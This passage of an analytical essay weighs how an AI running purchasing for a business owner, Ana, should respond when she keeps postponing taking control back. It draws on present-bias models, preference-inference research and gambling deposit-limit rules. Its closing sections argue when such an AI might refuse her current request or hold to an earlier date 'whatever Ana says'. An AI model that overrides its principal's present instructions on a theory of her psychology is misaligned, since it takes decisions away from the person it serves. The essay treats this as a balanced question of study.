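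An independent check would need the full log, the page from month 0 and the results of the skill check. The AI's summary of the log wouldn't be enough, because it could repeat the slant the check is meant to detect. Another copy of the same AI would be a weak judge, since it might accept the same framing. Sharma and colleagues' study has a similar weakness, because it used one Claude model to rate conversations with other Claude models. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, so a "mild" from the model counted as close to a "moderate" from a person.

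There is precedent for letting outsiders read such records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a project in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, chose their own questions and analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, information that might help people misuse its systems, confidential information and accuracy. But it chose the groups and supplied the tool they used, so they were only partly independent.

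Ana's firm needs something much smaller. Her accountant could read the six reports, compare a sample of invoices with the old prices, and, before the AI offers its own view, ask Ana why she wants more time. The accountant can't observe Ana's values directly either, and may have biases, such as a liking for tidy invoices. But unlike the AI, she doesn't get to run purchasing if she decides the request is genuine.

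## Combining the evidence, and what choices cannot reveal

Ana's accountant may now have the page from month 0, an answer about distant dates, a log and a series of requests. None of these is enough to settle why Ana wants more time, but together they may be better evidence than any one alone. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them. We start with a probability for each explanation and multiply it by how likely the new clue would be if that explanation were true. Then we rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

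### Two clues about Ana

Suppose that at month 6, before asking Ana anything, the accountant assigns a probability of 0.35 to a temporary circumstance, 0.35 to present bias, 0.20 to lasting information, and 0.10 to changed values. These numbers are illustrative, and the example leaves out mistaken forecasts for brevity.

Ana then says she still wants to keep a distant handback date of month 12 rather than move it to month 13. A month later she asks for another extension and gives a new reason.

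| Cause | Starting probability | Chance she keeps the distant date | After the first clue | Chance she asks again with a new reason | After both clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary circumstance | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Lasting information | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Changed values | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Present bias | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.7 | 0.74 |

The product for present bias is 0.35 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.22. The four products add up to about 0.30, and dividing the present-bias product by that total gives 0.74.

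Her answer about month 12 lowers the combined probability of the two lasting causes from 0.30 to about 0.07. It doesn't help distinguish present bias from a temporary circumstance, because she would probably give that answer in either case. The second request helps distinguish these two, because it is 3.5 times as likely under present bias as under a temporary circumstance.

The figure of 3.5 depends on treating month 7 as a fresh start, but busy months often follow one another. For example, an audit might find a problem with the stock records, and then the person who keeps them might go on leave. Even if Ana were just busy, she would then be quite likely to ask again, for a good new reason. If we raise that chance from 0.2 to 0.6, the probability of present bias after both clues is only about 0.52.

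The mistake would grow with every request. If Ana asks a third time with another new reason, and the accountant applies the same figures again, the probability of present bias rises to 0.90 with the 0.2 but only to 0.57 with the 0.6. So the accountant should find out what the months were like before counting requests. If month 7 was quiet and Ana's problem was only temporary, she would hardly ever have asked again. Setting that chance at 0.05 and keeping the other figures the same gives a probability of 0.88 for present bias.

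The starting probabilities also matter. An accountant who thinks most owners are simply busy might begin with 0.55 for a temporary circumstance and 0.15 for present bias. The same two clues would then raise her probability of present bias to 0.45.

Leaving out mistaken forecasts flatters present bias as well. Someone who wrongly expects next month to be easier would also keep the distant date, and would probably also come back with a new reason. If half of the 0.35 for present bias really belonged to mistaken forecasts, and they made both clues equally likely, each would end up at 0.37. The 0.74 is therefore better read as the probability that one or the other is at work. (The table also has no row for an Ana who is slightly busy and slightly biased and would have kept to the date if she had been only one of these.)

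### Inferring preferences and biases together

The accountant had to guess how likely each clue was under each cause. With a model of how people make decisions, we could calculate these probabilities instead. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) gave an early demonstration of this for preferences, beliefs and biases together, which they describe as only a first step.

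The simulated person walks around a small grid of streets, choosing whether to eat at a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a doughnut shop. Five things define her: how much she values each place, what she believes about which places are open, how steeply she discounts the future, how erratic her choices are, and whether she is time-consistent, naive or sophisticated.

A meal d steps away gets a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting. This is hyperbolic discounting. Like β, it gives the present extra weight, but the weight goes on falling gradually with distance. At each step she takes action a with a probability proportional to

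exp(α × EU(a))

where EU(a) is the discounted value she expects from the action. If α is zero she moves at random, and if it is very large she always takes the action that looks best. A naive walker expects to go on weighing the options as she does now. A sophisticated one knows that when she reaches the doughnut shop, the delay will be zero and the doughnut will get its full weight.

The program tries many combinations of these five things, calculates how likely each would be to produce the observed walk, and applies Bayes' rule.

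Suppose someone takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to another branch of the shop, closer to where she started. So either her choices are very erratic or she is naive, and preferred the cafe until she got near the doughnuts. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnut, or she wouldn't have set off for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

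Another walker reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. A sophisticated person would do this to avoid temptation. But if the noodle shop on her route was closed and she might not have known, she may have been heading there instead.

In a third example, the same person eats doughnuts on two walks and goes to the cafe on one. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, although counting her choices would suggest she prefers doughnuts, because her one long detour makes sense if she was avoiding temptation. This inference could help with Ana too, since she postpones far more often than she resumes.

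Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks:

- In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two walks that suggested she preferred the cafe. The explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it got the highest ratings.
- In the second, 31 people explained the walk that ended in the doughnut shop and 40 explained the detour, in their own words and without any history. They mostly suggested false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking one branch better than the other. The model's three likeliest kinds of explanation were the same as theirs.
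- In the third, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54 percent thought that the walker preferred the cafe.

The 54 percent is close to the model's 59 percent, but the first is the share of people who gave a particular answer, and the second is how confident a single observer should be according to the model. The reported margin of 7 percentage points also looks too small, since a 95 percent margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14 points. With either margin, the people may have been evenly split.

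Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the model captures how people reason about walkers. The walkers were drawings, so they had no actual preferences to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human guesses.

The first two experiments differed in several ways, so we can't attribute the difference in people's explanations to the walker's history alone. But people plausibly saw temptation more readily because they knew where the walker usually liked to eat. Ana's accountant is mostly in the position of the people who saw no history, since Ana has never taken purchasing back before.

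### What later work has added

Evans and colleagues chose the formula for the bias in advance. An AI could instead try to learn from data how people go wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found this very difficult, even when the program was given some of the true rewards. Learning the biases helped a little, but replacing an exact, slightly wrong model of rationality with a neural network that imitated people's planning did much more harm. With only seven requests from one owner, a rough formula for present bias is probably better than trying to learn Ana's habits from scratch.

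A bias can even be informative once we know its form. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares correct and incorrect models of biased people in tasks that include simulated driving, and its subtitle describes irrationality as both bad and good for inference. The walker in the doughnut shop shows how it could help. If she had gone straight to the cafe, we would have learned only that she preferred it. Because she gave in on the way, we also learn that her preference for the cafe was slight.

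Other researchers try to separate what people want from what they believe. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a person who watches short clips of a robot and picks the better one. She wants the robot to reach some treasure quickly, and wrongly believes that if the robot leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, near the treasure. So she prefers the clip in which it moves left. An observer who assumed her beliefs were correct would conclude she liked the left side for its own sake.

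Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to score each clip by

r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) + V

where r is the reward at each step and V is how well the person expects things to go after the clip ends. The AI estimates both. Her mistake about the grid then shows up in V, and r still says that she wants the treasure. They prove that r captures her goals if her choices between clips match her preferences over the futures she imagines.

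If Ana makes enough choices, this could help separate a mistaken forecast from changed values. It wouldn't help detect present bias, because the proof assumes she compares futures by their long-run rewards and gives no extra weight to the present.

How long people take to choose may also help. If Ana answers the question about month 12 at once, her preference is probably strong, whereas a long pause suggests that she finds the dates almost equally good. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) used data from 100 people who each made about 141 choices between sums of money on different dates. The researchers fitted a model to each person's first 100 choices, and it predicted the rest more accurately when it also used response times. But Ana may be slow to answer an email simply because she is away from her desk, so the method would need an interview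 or something similar.

Recent models also allow for more kinds of error. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with discounting, short-sighted planning, random lapses and a tendency to repeat the previous action. It studies the choices of language models, but Ana could easily have the same tendency to repeat if she replies "same again" every month. Each addition makes the model more realistic but also adds another possible explanation for the same seven requests.

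### Behaviour without assumptions

These methods all assume something about the mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI can't avoid making such an assumption, however much behaviour it observes.

They describe a person by two things. A reward function, R, says how good each action is for the person in each situation. A planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's good sense and all her biases. If π is the complete list of what she would do in every situation, then

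p(R) = π

Suppose the AI already knows her policy π perfectly, so it would learn nothing by watching her for longer. It still has to split π into values and errors, and any reward function will fit π with a suitable planner.

Here are some ways to explain everything Ana does:

- She cares about nothing, and just happens to behave like this.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
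- She hates doing exactly what she does at each moment, and always picks the worst option available.
- Take any sensible account of her values and biases and reverse both. If the sensible account says that she wants purchasing back and puts it off, the reversed one says that she wants to be rid of it and goes about this in exactly the wrong way.

This problem is more basic than the one raised by the economists' results on reversed plans and completion times. Those results leave open how biased Ana is, but the economists still assume that she is trying to get what she wants.

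Bayes' rule can't help us choose between these accounts. They all predict the same behaviour, so each new observation multiplies their probabilities by the same number. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where if two theories always make the same predictions, it hardly matters which we use to make them. But an AI deciding whether to give back control of purchasing will do opposite things under a sensible account and its reverse.

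We can't rule out the odd accounts by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists normally do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. The first three accounts are very simple by this measure, because each needs only a line or two more once we have a program for π. The reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one, since it adds little more than two minus signs.

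They also argue that a sensible account is likely to be longer than the odd ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. For example, it must explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this only as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. If Ana's behaviour really does come from values and errors, a sensible account could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce it. Simplicity would then favour the sensible account over the first three, but not over the reversed one, which is about the same length.

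Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. A few such assumptions about values and planning might let an AI infer the rest from data.

One of their examples is a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and think that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and think he has the better cards because he seems confident. Her call fits both explanations. If we could see that she worked out the odds from the cards and called because they were good, we would say that she wanted the money. In practice we would watch what she did when she knew her opponent's hand, but that relies on ordinary assumptions about people, such as that someone who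 bets when she knows she will win is not trying to lose.

In Ana's case, too, fairly ordinary assumptions are enough to rule out all four odd accounts. We assume that she doesn't systematically aim at the opposite of what she wants, that she finds tedious work unpleasant, and that her saying she wants purchasing back is some evidence that she does.

The assumptions that separate present bias from changed values are harder to agree on. The accountant's 0.9 for present bias depends on the assumption that Ana's choice about month 12 reflects her values more clearly than her choice about today. That is reasonable, but no amount of data about her choices could confirm it. People may also disagree more in cases like this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which people disagreed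 about which of two answers to a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

### A gym membership with two explanations

Even if we accept all these assumptions and know exactly how Ana discounts the future, her behaviour may still not reveal what she wants. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* for hyperbolic discounting and for almost any other pattern of discounting that makes people time-inconsistent.

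They introduce such people with a gym example. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and the benefits, which arrive one step after exercising, are worth 30. Going home at any point is worth 0. The person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

At the start, buying a membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of person:

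- A resolute person sticks to the ranking she had at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive person buys it, expecting to exercise, and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't buy it.

The example shows that her ranking changes, but not that her values are hidden. To show that they are hidden, we can change the rewards without changing a naive person's behaviour. Suppose another person simply likes having a membership, so buying one is worth 1 to her, while exercise is worth −1.5 and its benefits are worth only 1.

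| | Person who values exercise | Person who likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1.5 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 1 |
| Buying, as she sees it at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising, as she sees it once she is a member | −1 | −1 |
| Exercising and its benefits, with no discounting | 14 | −0.5 |

Both people buy the membership and go home. If their choices were slightly erratic, they would also slip up equally often, because each option looks exactly as good to one as to the other. An observer who knew their discounting precisely could not tell them apart even after watching them a million times. But exercising would make the first person much better off and the second slightly worse off.

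Skalse and Abate show that the problem in the gym example arises in nearly all tasks that always end after a limited number of steps. Whatever the person's true rewards are, other rewards would produce the same behaviour, given how she discounts, but would make a different course of action best for someone who discounted differently. This holds whenever the two people weigh the next step against the present differently. We change that weighting when we set aside Ana's present bias and ask what would be best for her in the long run.

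The proof shows only that such a rival set of rewards exists, and it may not be plausible. Most people who pay for a gym membership probably do want to get fit. The proof also covers only what we can learn by watching someone in one fixed situation, and a new situation may help. Suppose we let both people make a binding choice at the start about what they will do after buying the membership. For the person who values exercise, being bound to exercise is worth 1 and going home is worth −1. For the person who likes having a membership, the figures are about 0.58 and 1. The first person now chooses to exercise, and the second chooses to go home.

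Ana's handback is ambiguous in a similar way. If she sets a date and then postpones it, she may badly want purchasing back, or she may like having a handback date in her diary and never have much wanted the job. Even if the AI knew her β exactly, it would need separate evidence of how much she values control, such as the invoices or a binding choice she made early.

### Whether Ana has a true preference

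When we set β to 1 and say that resuming at month 6 is worth 8 to Ana, we treat her long-run view as her real one and her reluctance on the day as interference. Some economists and philosophers doubt that people have a real preference of this kind.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose judging a person's welfare from her choices alone, with no claims about the aims behind them. Under their method, one option is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice between them changes with the conditions, the method does not rank them.

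One proposed way to decide which differences between two choices count as mere conditions is to imagine handing the decision to someone else. If a planner has to give a person either a red car or a green one, he can ask which she would choose, because the colours stay the same whoever decides. But the day on which she would make the choice herself is not part of his decision. On this view, an AI deciding for Ana should treat an audit in month 6 as a feature of that date, because the extra work falls on her whoever picks the date. It should treat the day on which she chooses as a mere condition.

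Suppose Ana chooses only between firm options, so she can't ask for a further extension later. With a mild bias, β = 0.9, she prefers resuming at month 6 to never resuming, whether she chooses at month 0 (7.2 against 0) or at month 6 (6.2 against 0). By this method, then, resuming is better for her than a permanent transfer. The method doesn't rank month 6 against month 7, because she picks month 6 in advance and month 7 on the day. With β = 0.5, neither this method nor the more cautious test described earlier rules out the permanent transfer.

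This caution avoids overclaiming, but it leaves the AI without guidance in the cases where it needs some. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to set aside some choices for good reasons, such as confusion or manipulation. Setting aside everything Ana chooses on the handback date would restore the long-run view. But they also note that the argument can run either way. One could argue that people judge best from a distance, where they aren't tempted, or that they judge an experience best while they are having it and overthink it from afar. The choices alone can't show which view is right.

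Bernheim has also argued against the alternative of defining welfare as well-being and either inferring it from choices or measuring it directly. He thinks both approaches face serious conceptual difficulties.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, attack the idea of a hidden true preference more directly. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues say this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They argue that economists study the shell in detail but assume the agent's rationality without explaining how it works.

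They cite an experiment in which students given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Already having the mug seems a poor reason for such a large difference. But we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and there may be no correct figure for an inner agent to know. They make the same point about the snack study in Amsterdam. People's hunger affected what they ordered for the following week, but that doesn't make an apple a more rational choice than a chocolate bar.

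They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If several companies sell identical electricity and a customer picks a more expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, that is a mistake, because the options can be ranked objectively. Ana's case is only partly like this. If she believes that next month's work will be lighter and the records show that it won't be, she is wrong. But her reluctance to spend today on the phone to suppliers is not an error of reasoning, because the day really will be unpleasant.

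The main targets of the criticism are the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who argue for steering people towards better choices, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a version of the approach. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Econ within* (2016), their reply to Hausman, that he doesn't fully endorse what they criticise. Thoma (2020) calls the criticism powerful and asks how economists could then measure welfare without becoming paternalistic.

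Bernheim and Rangel's method largely avoids this criticism, because it doesn't depend on any claim about what Ana wants deep down. The long-run view is more exposed to it, because treating Ana at β = 1 as the real Ana looks very much like saying that there is a patient owner inside the impatient one. Bernheim and Rangel's followers face the same criticism if they set aside her choices on the day because those choices don't express her real aims, since that also assumes a patient owner inside her.

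*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a way to keep the idea of true preferences without assuming that a rational agent exists inside the person. It distinguishes rationality as a way of reasoning from rationality as a requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. On the second view, Ana's true preference is the one she would have if her attitudes were coherent. This answers the complaint about psychology but does less to show how she should resolve the conflict, because her attitudes would be coherent either if she resumed at month 6 and was glad of it, or if she gave up on purchasing and stopped setting dates.

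So if the accountant's figure of 0.74 is right, Ana would probably choose differently from a distance. That doesn't make her wish to wait 74 percent likely to be a mistake, because someone still has to decide how much the distant choice should count.

Ana could do this herself by saying, on the page from month 0, how much weight the AI should give to a request made on the handback date. Nobody would then need a theory of her real self. Infante and colleagues might reply that this lets one of her two conflicting views decide between them, because she fills in the page at month 0, when the job is six months away. She could answer the question again at month 3, and once more after she has taken purchasing back and knows what it was like. If she gives the same answer each time, it is at least hard to see who would have a better claim to decide.

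## Responding while the cause is uncertain

When Ana asks for another month, the AI has at best a probability that present bias explains the request, and it still has to answer her. Suppose that granting a request that came from present bias loses her 6 units, and that returning purchasing against a well-founded wish loses her 9. If p is the probability of present bias, agreeing has an expected loss of 6p and holding to the date has an expected loss of 9(1 − p). Holding is better when

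9(1 − p) < 6p

which means that p is above 0.6. The accountant's two clues gave 0.74 or 0.52, depending on whether busy months tend to follow one another. So the AI should hold to the date on one assumption and agree on the other, and it may have no good way to choose between them.

The losses are made up, and they matter as much as the probability. If each error lost her 6, the threshold would be 0.5, and even a probability of 0.52 would favour holding. Using the probability of present bias is also a simplification, because waiting can be sensible even when present bias influences the choice.

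### A short extension with a fixed review

The AI could instead extend its control for one month and schedule a review at the end. Suppose she loses 2 units either way. If the cause is present bias, she loses a month of control and the time the review takes. If her wish is well founded, she goes through a review she didn't need.

| Probability of present bias | Agree | Hold to the date | Extend for a month, then review |
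|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 2 |
| 0.74 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 2 |

The extension has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between about 0.33 and 0.78, so the AI no longer has to work out which of the accountant's figures is right.

Extending for a month and then reviewing works only if the review settles the matter. Suppose each review has a chance q of ending in another month's extension, which loses another 2 units. On average there will be 1/(1 − q) extensions, with a total loss of 2/(1 − q). If the probability of present bias is 0.74, holding to the date becomes the better choice once q is above about 0.15. If it is 0.52, agreeing outright becomes better once q is above about 0.36. After three extensions, Ana has lost 6 units, as much as if the AI had agreed outright to a request that came from present bias.

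So when the AI grants the extension, it should write down the criteria for the review. Ana might agree, for instance, to take purchasing back at month 7 if the audit is over by then. If the only question at month 7 is whether she still wants more time, a present-biased Ana will say yes.

Another drawback of short extensions is that they are easy to ask for. With β at 0.9, Ana postponed at month 6 because resuming at month 7 was worth 6.3 to her and resuming at once was worth 6.2. If the shortest extension were two months, waiting would be worth only 5.4, and she would resume on time. But a longer minimum wouldn't get her to resume on time with β at 0.5, and she would lose an extra month if she needed only a one-month extension.

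The AI could also grant the first extension easily and make each later one harder to get. In *Incentives for Procrastinators*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) study how to reward someone for finishing a job when the effort varies and waiting is sometimes efficient. They find that if only the person doing the job knows how much effort it takes, the best scheme for procrastinators typically punishes delay more heavily as time passes. Ana's AI could accept her word for the first extension, ask for a fact that her accountant can check for the second, and require a wait before the third.

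### Making the job smaller

Before considering an extension, the AI can try less intrusive responses. The least intrusive is to ask Ana why she wants more time and record her answer, which takes a few minutes and lets the later review check her reason. The AI can then make it easier for her to resume control.

When the effort is the same every month, naive Ana's condition for postponing becomes c(1 − β) > βv. She therefore resumes at once only if

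c < βv/(1 − β)

This assumes, as before, that resuming next month beats never resuming. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) derives the same limit for each stage of a project with no deadline. When v is 1, the limit is 9 if β is 0.9 and 1 if β is 0.5.

If β is 0.9, cutting the effort from 10 to 8 is enough to stop her postponing. If β is 0.5, even cutting it to 4 only reduces the advantage of waiting from 4.5 to 1.5, so she still postpones. To reduce the effort, the AI could write a page on each supplier, list current prices and arrange the phone calls. It should finish this before the handback date, because if it promises to have everything ready next month, even time-consistent Ana has a reason to wait.

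Making it easier for Ana to resume control is useful whatever the cause. If she has learned that the AI buys well and v has fallen to 0.4, resuming at month 6 is worth −2.8 to her when it takes 10 units of effort and 3.2 when it takes 4. If resuming takes almost no effort and she still doesn't want to, effort was probably not the reason she asked the AI to keep control.

Splitting the job into parts often doesn't help. Suppose Ana can take back half the suppliers for 5 units of effort and gain 0.5 a month. This halves the effort, but it also halves what she loses by waiting. With β at 0.9, taking back that half now is worth 3.1 and taking it back next month is worth 3.15, half the earlier figures, so she postpones it too. The same happens if she splits the job into ten equal parts, or a hundred.

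Splitting the job does help if the benefits come only at the end. Suppose Ana does 5 units of work in month 6 and 5 in month 7, and gets control of purchasing back only after both. Delaying either half delays the whole benefit. At month 6, starting is worth 5.8 to her and waiting 5.4. At month 7, finishing is worth 10.3 and waiting 9.9. So she has control back by the end of month 7, whereas she would have kept putting off the job if it were in one piece.

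But the AI shouldn't leave the split to her. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that naive people like to start with an easy stage and leave the hard one for later, so they are likely to start and not finish. If Ana can choose her own schedule, she would rather do half a unit in month 6 and 9.5 in month 7, because that plan is worth 6.25 to her. But in month 7, 9.5 units is just over her limit, and she never does the rest. If early work has to be redone after a delay, a naive person may even keep repeating the first stage. Ana, for example, might reread the price lists every few months and never ring a supplier.

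### Returning part of the control

Returning half the suppliers reduces Ana's effort and her benefit in the same proportion, so if she is naive it gives her no new reason to start. The AI could instead keep placing the orders and give her back the approval of new suppliers and large contracts. Suppose this takes her 2 units of effort and gives her 0.5 a month, because she cares most about those decisions. She then takes it back at once if β is above 0.8, compared with about 0.91 for the whole job.

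The rest of the job then takes 8 units of effort for the other 0.5 a month, and she would do it at once only if β were above about 0.94. So a partial return may leave the AI placing orders permanently. That could be fine, since Ana would have the decisions that matter to her and enough practice to judge the AI's work. But she should choose it as a new agreement, because otherwise she would be drifting into leaving the AI with half of purchasing, just as she drifted into leaving it with all of it.

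### A wait before confirming

A more demanding response is to make Ana wait before she confirms her request. In the β model the wait shouldn't help, because if she confirms on a day when the job is due, she faces the same comparison as before.

In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) nevertheless found that waiting changed people's choices. They paid 122 online workers $20 to count zeros in tables, at about a minute per table. Each worker divided the work between two one-hour periods, and postponing work usually meant doing more, such as 60 tables later instead of 40 now. Some workers chose as soon as they had seen the options. Others had a free hour after seeing the options, then chose between working immediately and working later.

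The workers who waited assigned 17 percent more tables to the first period than those who didn't, and the share of choices that put all the work first was 73 percent rather than 46. Another group had a free hour before seeing the options and chose much like the people who hadn't waited, so an hour's rest was not enough to produce the effect. A further group saw the options and chose straight away, but for two periods that began an hour later. Present bias should have mattered less for them, yet their choices shifted only about a quarter as much as those of the workers who waited. Imas and colleagues conclude that people used the wait to think through what each option would be like. They also find some present bias, with β at about 0.91, but the wait had an additional effect.

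In a laboratory version with 72 people and no phones, the effect was 14 percent. The researchers also tested the idea at a grocery shop in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where 258 customers received a coupon for one bag of flour, which grew by a bag for each day they kept it, up to five. Of the customers who could use the coupon at once, 25 percent took the single bag, compared with 9 percent of those who had to wait a day first. This result is weaker evidence, because the customers who could use it at once were already in the shop and may have wanted to save a trip or doubted that the offer would last.

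The experiments involved small decisions over hours or days. Imas and colleagues leave open how long a wait should be, whether it works when the stakes are higher and whether it wears off with repeated use, and all three matter for Ana. Still, the experiments suggest that the AI should lay out her options a week or two before the handback date and ask for her decision on that date. If the wait began at month 6 and the AI kept control during it, she would get some of the delay she wanted just by asking.

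### Gambling limits

Online gambling operators have used rules of this kind for years. Customers can cap how much they deposit or lose, and *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports that they can typically lower a cap immediately but must wait to raise it. The British rule, set out in the response to the Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation*, has applied since 31 October 2025. Operators must apply a reduction immediately unless a technical failure prevents it. They may raise a limit only after at least 24 hours, and only if the customer then actively confirms the request.

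The rule treats the two directions differently because impulse is the main worry in only one of them. Ana's agreement could do the same. The AI would return purchasing as soon as it safely could if she wanted it back early. She would have to wait and then confirm before leaving it with the AI for longer.

Some respondents to the consultation wanted a delay longer than 24 hours. The Gambling Commission replied that a much longer one might lead customers to remove their limits or never set any. The risk is real because few people set limits voluntarily. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* cites an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers in which 1.31 percent set a limit voluntarily. Heavy gamblers who set a limit cut their spending more than gamblers who didn't, but people who choose a limit may already want to cut down, so we can learn little from this about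 the delay. Likewise, if moving a handback date is too much trouble, Ana may not agree to one next time.

The Commission also closed a loophole that let customers get around the delay by setting a new limit over a different period. The rule now treats this, and removing a limit, as an increase. Similarly, if Ana asks the AI to drop the handback date, or to start a "new" agreement on the day the old one ends, the AI should treat that as a request to postpone.

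A delay can also work without a confirmation. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* describes a Finnish trial in which a higher limit took effect seven days after the customer changed it. For Ana, the equivalent would be a month's notice. At month 5 the job isn't due yet, so present-biased Ana wouldn't ask to move the date. Unlike a confirmation on the day, a notice rule counters present bias in the model. But it rules out an extension for an audit she hears about in the last week, so it needs exceptions.

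### What surviving a wait proves

If Ana confirms her request after two weeks, she has had time to think about it, and it was probably not a slip or a passing mood. But it may still come from present bias. A gambler quoted in *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences*, who had set limits and later raised them, said, "You've just got to sit out three weeks". In *‘Out of sight, out of mind’*, a participant in the German focus groups said that people spend a compulsory five-minute break getting food or going to the toilet.

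Suppose Ana would confirm her request 95 percent of the time if her wish were well founded and 80 percent of the time if it came from present bias. A confirmation would then lower the probability of present bias only from 0.52 to 0.48. If she withdrew the request, the probability would rise to about 0.81, but the AI would no longer have a request to decide on.

A confirmation can also become a formality. *What do they say they are doing?*, an analysis of Swedish gambling operators' plans for protecting customers, found that customers can often bypass their old limit by confirming that they can manage a higher one. If the AI only asks Ana whether she is sure, it will learn similarly little from her answer.

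### Holding to the date

The most intrusive response is for the AI to stop buying at month 6 whatever Ana says. On the earlier figures, this is the best choice only when the probability of present bias is above about 0.78. Even then, the AI should finish the orders it has placed and warn her in good time, because a factory that runs out of steel loses much more than 9 units. Ana could also hand purchasing to another AI the same afternoon, leaving her with no record from month 0 and no review.

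### Whose instruction should prevail

The calculation so far compares only expected losses. But Ana gave one instruction at month 0 and another at month 6, and someone could think that one of them has authority whatever the losses are.

The case for following her current request is that she owns the firm, will live with the result and knows more than she did at month 0. An AI that overrules its principal because of a theory about her psychology also sets a worrying precedent, even when the theory is right. The main objection is that she makes a new request each month, and following each one can make the transfer of control permanent. The usual worry about an AI that disobeys is also weaker here, because the AI would be giving up power that it could keep by obeying.

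The AI has a strong reason to follow Ana's earlier instruction if she asked to be held to it, as some patients do with self-binding directives. She gave it when both dates were far off, and for exactly this situation. If the AI always gave in, nobody could use it to bind themselves, and a sophisticated Ana with β at 0.5 would lose the 8 units that a firm date is worth to her. O'Donoghue and Rabin call present bias an "error" because the person disagrees with it at every other moment of her life, though they add that readers needn't accept this. The objection is that Ana, unlike those patients, can still think the matter over at month 6, and may have learned something she couldn't have allowed for. The case for holding her to the date is also weaker if she set it without asking to be held to it, because she was then only stating a plan.

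A third view is that the AI should prefer whatever is easiest to reverse while it is still unsure. At month 6 this favours a short extension, because waiting by mistake would lose Ana one month's benefit, while resuming by mistake would use 10 units of effort she can't get back. But a series of extensions can be irreversible even when each one looks easy to undo. If Ana gets rusty, as in the earlier example, resuming stops being worthwhile at month 9, after three extensions. The AI would therefore have to judge each extension by where the series is likely to lead, which again requires an estimate of the cause.

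The reversible choice seems the best default when Ana has left no instruction about late requests, provided that the number of extensions is limited. If she has left an instruction, the AI should usually follow it, which may not require refusing her. On her page from month 0, Ana wrote, "Show me this page and ask me why before you agree". The AI can do that and still give her the month. If she had written "Refuse me, whatever I say", the AI would have to disobey either that instruction or her new request. Which one it should follow would then depend, as before, on whether she has learned something since month 0 that would have changed her mind.
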